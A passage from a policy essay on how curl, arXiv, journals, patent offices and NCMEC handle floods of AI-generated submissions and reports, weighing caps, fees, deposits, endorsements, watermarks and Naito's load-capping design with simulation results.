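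Ending the rewards removed a motive for sending junk. curl had paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why submitters labeled every report critical. But skilled researchers who earn part of their living from rewards lose that income, and a project that depends on them may hear about fewer serious flaws.

Ending the rewards seems to have had little effect at curl. On 4 February 2026, a few days after they ended, Stenberg wrote that the early data suggested the change might not make much difference. A developer from another project, which had never paid rewards, told him that its security reports had risen by 600 per cent. The better reports that curl received from March onwards were probably due more to improved AI tools, and their number doubled, when you would expect removing a reward to reduce it. Ending the rewards may still have driven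 away some people who reported only for the money. Measuring that would require comparing similar projects with and without rewards over the same months, and Stenberg's informal poll didn't separate the two groups.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested instead charging a $10 deposit for each report and paying back $20 if the bug is real. If a project returned only the $10, a careful sender who is right nine times in ten would lose an average of $1 per report, and a careless one who is right one time in 20 would lose $9.50. But if the project still paid $500 for a minor flaw, the careless sender would expect $25 in rewards per report, and the deposit would have to exceed about $26 to make such reports unprofitable. Deposits therefore work best where rewards are small. They also exclude people who can't easily send money, and they give every rejected reporter a reason to argue.

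### arXiv's four rules

arXiv introduced four restrictions within a year. The first, in October 2025, was the computer science section's refusal of review articles and position papers without prior peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv considered many of the review articles little more than annotated bibliographies, and authors now have to prove that a journal or conference has accepted the paper. This moves the checking to referees who are often overloaded themselves.

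*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that the section received about 12,000 review papers and 141,000 other papers in 2025, and that AI generated 4,783 of the reviews and 26,801 of the others. If these estimates are right, a rule that stopped every AI-generated review would have removed only 15 per cent of the AI-generated papers, and about 60 per cent of the reviews it covered were not AI-generated. The rule covers nearly half of the papers in Computers & Society but only 3 per cent of those in Computer Vision. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) adds that requiring earlier peer review makes access to the archive depend on referees' judgements, whereas dissenting papers could otherwise appear there even if referees disliked them.

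Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. arXiv made the change to curb fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The requirement is hardest on newcomers who know nobody in the field, and established authors must now decide whom to vouch for. It also does nothing to stop established authors from submitting too many weak papers.

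In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. This high standard protects innocent authors but catches only careless ones. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could police them at scale. Bans may become rarer as AI tools make fewer obvious mistakes, even if authors check no more carefully, so a fall in bans would be poor evidence that the rule works.

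The fourth rule, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. September's 40,363 submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors sent many low-quality papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

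In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4 per cent more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only 1 per cent. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown about 3 per cent a month on average. The cap may therefore have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too short to tell, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

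A cap of two papers has no effect on people who send one or two, and in mathematics they seem to account for most of the growth. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Counting the paper against every author would prevent this, but *Position* (2026), which discusses caps at machine learning conferences, suggests that teams would mostly drop minor authors from the list and submit the paper anyway.

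SocArXiv, a social science archive, limited submissions by topic rather than by person. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A topic limit is easy to apply and hard to evade, but it excludes good work on the subject along with bad.

### Charging for submission

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that *California Management Review* introduced submission fees on 1 September 2026 because its caps had proved insufficient. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 economics journals already charged a submission fee, including 68 per cent of the top 50 but 2 per cent of the bottom 50.

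A fee can relieve one journal without reducing referees' total work. Suppose a paper goes to four journals in turn and each asks two referees for a report, making eight reports. If the first journal introduces a fee and the author replaces it with another journal that is free, referees still write eight reports. Fourie shows that the total falls only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose journals that ask for fewer reports.

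Fees and caps also select different papers. Suppose a wealthy author has papers worth 9 and 2, and a poorer author has papers worth 8 and 1. If only the wealthy author can afford the fee, the journal reviews the 9 and the 2. With a cap of one paper each, it reviews the 9 and the 8 for the same amount of work. Now suppose both authors can pay, and one has papers worth 9 and 8 while the other has papers worth 3 and 2. A well-chosen fee brings in the 9 and the 8, but the cap brings in the 9 and the 3. Caps therefore work better when authors differ widely in their ability to pay, and fees work better when a few authors write most of the best papers. Theorists were studying fees before AI began writing papers, and *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a recent model in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions.

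Patent offices also charge by the size of an application. The European Patent Office charges for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent protects) after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it raised its claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research cited by Naito. In Japan, requesting an examination costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim. Because this fee is due only when someone requests examination, it did not prevent the surge in applications in December 2025, but it may limit how many of them reach an examiner.

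### What a report must contain

US platforms have to report the abuse material they know about, so NCMEC can ask them for better reports but not for fewer. The clearer options that Pfefferkorn wanted on the CyberTipline form could, for example, distinguish a synthetic image from a known photograph in training data. The form also had no specific field for the identifier of a hash match. The effects of such changes can still only be predicted. Clearer options would probably have prevented much of the confusion over Amazon's reports, but investigators still couldn't have used those reports.

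Compulsory fields could make reports more usable, but if the system refused incomplete reports, a platform that really didn't know a user's location might be unable to report a child in danger. If it accepted any entry, a company in a hurry could type in a placeholder. NCMEC could instead accept every report, automatically send the company a list of anything missing, and keep incomplete reports in a separate queue that staff still check for urgent cases. Most of the extra work would fall to platforms, which often hold the missing information.

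Companies now risk fines only for reporting too little. Fining them for every report that turned out to be unfounded would encourage them to drop doubtful cases, including some real ones. Fining them for leaving out information they hold would do less harm, because they could avoid the fine by sending a complete report.

Software projects can be stricter, because most people who find a flaw have no duty to report it. A project can refuse any report that lacks a short program demonstrating the flaw. This rule will exclude some researchers who find a real flaw but can't write the program. AI systems also make convincing demonstrations easy to invent, so the rule helps only if the project runs the program.

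AI developers can also mark the files their systems generate, with a label stored in the file or a hidden signal that software can read. Checking for a mark takes reviewers almost no effort, but a missing mark proves little. Suppose an investigator has 1,000 unfamiliar images, half of them synthetic, and 60 per cent of the synthetic ones carry a mark. Software can pick out those 300, but 200 of the remaining 700 are also synthetic, so the investigator still can't assume that an unmarked image is a photograph. A marked image may also be an altered picture of a real child, so a mark can help investigators sort images but isn't enough reason to close a case.

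### Naito's design: count, cap and wait

A cap on the number of submissions doesn't limit their size, so authors can put more into each one. Naito's Flow-by-Flow tries to limit the total load, λτ, without judging content. Software could misjudge content, and having people judge it would use up the time the design is meant to protect.

The design starts with a score based on features that software can count, such as pages, claims and references:

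S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is the submission's count divided by the median for past submissions, and each w is a weight. Suppose all weights are 1 and the medians are 40 pages, 15 claims and 20 references. An application with 80 pages, 30 claims and 10 references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Its short reference list doesn't offset the other two features, because no factor can fall below 1. The medians come from a fixed period, ideally before AI writing became common, so that longer submissions don't gradually raise them.

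The institution also caps staff review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over. Submissions with ordinary scores go straight into the queue if a verified sender submits them within a set allowance. For anything larger or more frequent, the sender has to wait first. In Naito's example, the sender waits at an office that checks identity at the start and the end, and then receives a code that admits one submission. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait, which the sender can divide into sessions.

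Companies can hire people to wait for them, but every extra submission still takes up somebody's time. If they pay $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60. That would deter someone who files thousands of applications worth an average of $50 each, but not someone with a patent worth $10,000.

The cap protects reviewers from overwork but doesn't keep the backlog short. If demand starts at the unit's capacity and grows by 30 per cent a year, after ten years the unit can admit only about 7 per cent of it without falling further behind.

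Naito compared the full design with hiring and training alone in 100,000 simulated cases, each with randomly chosen assumptions. In the median case, load exceeded capacity in year eight with the design and in year five without it, and the median gain was three years. The remaining cases in each row below were ties.

| Assumptions | Design lasts longer | Hiring alone lasts longer | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
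| Naito's main ranges | 91.2 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 3 years |
| Submissions can rise by only a quarter, instead of doubling | 99.3 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent | 4 years |
| Score halves the load at first, with no effect after five years | 19.9 per cent | 31.4 per cent | None |
| Score has no effect | 16.1 per cent | 54.9 per cent | A loss of 1 year |

The advantage depends on how long the score keeps working. If its effect fades within about six years, the design outlasts hiring in fewer than half of the cases, however strong the effect was at first. Naito thinks applicants might learn to beat the score within one or two years, because AI systems are good at rewriting a text to fit a limit.

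These results rest on assumptions, not measurements. Naito assumed that the score would initially cut the load by 50 to 95 per cent and that this effect would take five to 50 years to disappear, but no institution has tried the design. Nor has anyone tested the combined score against actual review times in these fields. The simulation also leaves out two effects. A cap might lead people to write denser submissions, which would weaken the design, and overloaded reviewers become less accurate, which would make hiring alone look worse.

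The cap on submissions looks more robust than the score. It does badly in the last row partly because Naito assumed that running the design would slow hiring. When he dropped that assumption for the cap alone, the cap never did worse than hiring alone, and it lasted longer in about 80 per cent of cases where submissions grew by 50 to 100 per cent a year. If time per item did not grow, the cap kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. Naito therefore suggests that journals and private platforms try caps on submissions and on review time first, and does not recommend the waiting path in its present form.

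### Who loses access

Limits can shut out people who have done nothing wrong. A company barely notices a two-hour wait, but someone in a remote area may lose a day's pay, and a disabled applicant may be unable to make the journey. A fee that means little to a large laboratory can be too high for a researcher in a poor country. Newcomers have no reputation and often nobody to endorse them. Naito accepts that disadvantaged applicants would bear part of the design's burden, in return for a few more years of proper review that may never come.

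Naito replies that overloaded reviewers also favour insiders, because they fall back on reputation and affiliation. This argument is strong where review has already become cursory. Elsewhere, a limit is sure to impose a burden now to prevent a problem that may not arise. Waivers can help, but without limits of their own they become a way around the rule.

arXiv's cap on submissions also hurts productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting how much science enters the record based on how much time its moderators have, and that rejected papers count towards the cap. A researcher whose good paper is wrongly rejected therefore loses half of the month's allowance.

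Limits can also delay urgent reports. A researcher who uses up a monthly allowance by the tenth may then find a dangerous flaw and have to wait until the next month to report it. Attackers face no such limit and, as Stenberg warns, can find the same flaws with the same tools. An exception for urgent reports is easy to abuse if it relies on the sender's own description. Patent applications are easier to delay, because an office can record the legal date at filing and the applicant keeps priority while the application waits.

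For crimes against children, these objections are decisive. If NCMEC had turned away every tenth report in 2025 without looking at the content, it would have lost about 5,300 of its 53,000 urgent ones, assuming they were evenly spread. A cap per company would most affect the largest platforms, which a great many children use. A fee, an identity check or a wait could stop a frightened child from reporting. Naito's examples are patents, court filings and peer review, and he concedes that a cap would be much harder to justify even for court filings, because people have a right to use the courts.

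### Voluntary submissions and mandatory reports

An institution can reasonably limit papers, patent applications and most bug reports, as long as newcomers and urgent cases can still get through. It can't limit mandatory reports, so it has to make each one quicker to handle, which reduces the handling time τ but not the arrival rate λ.

| Measure | Voluntary submissions | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
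| Cap per sender | Suitable with verified identity | Unsuitable |
| Fee or deposit | Suitable with waivers | Unsuitable |
| Verified identity | Suitable with a route for newcomers | Suitable for companies |
| End of rewards | Worth trying, but weak evidence of an effect | Irrelevant |
| Minimum content | Refuse incomplete submissions | Accept them and ask for the rest |
| Consequences for bad submissions | Suspend senders who fabricate evidence | Penalise companies that leave out what they know |
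| Marks on generated files | Some help with sorting | Some help with sorting |

Tips from the public are voluntary, but a tip line should treat them like mandatory reports and accept them without a cap, a fee or proof of identity, because the sender may be the victim.
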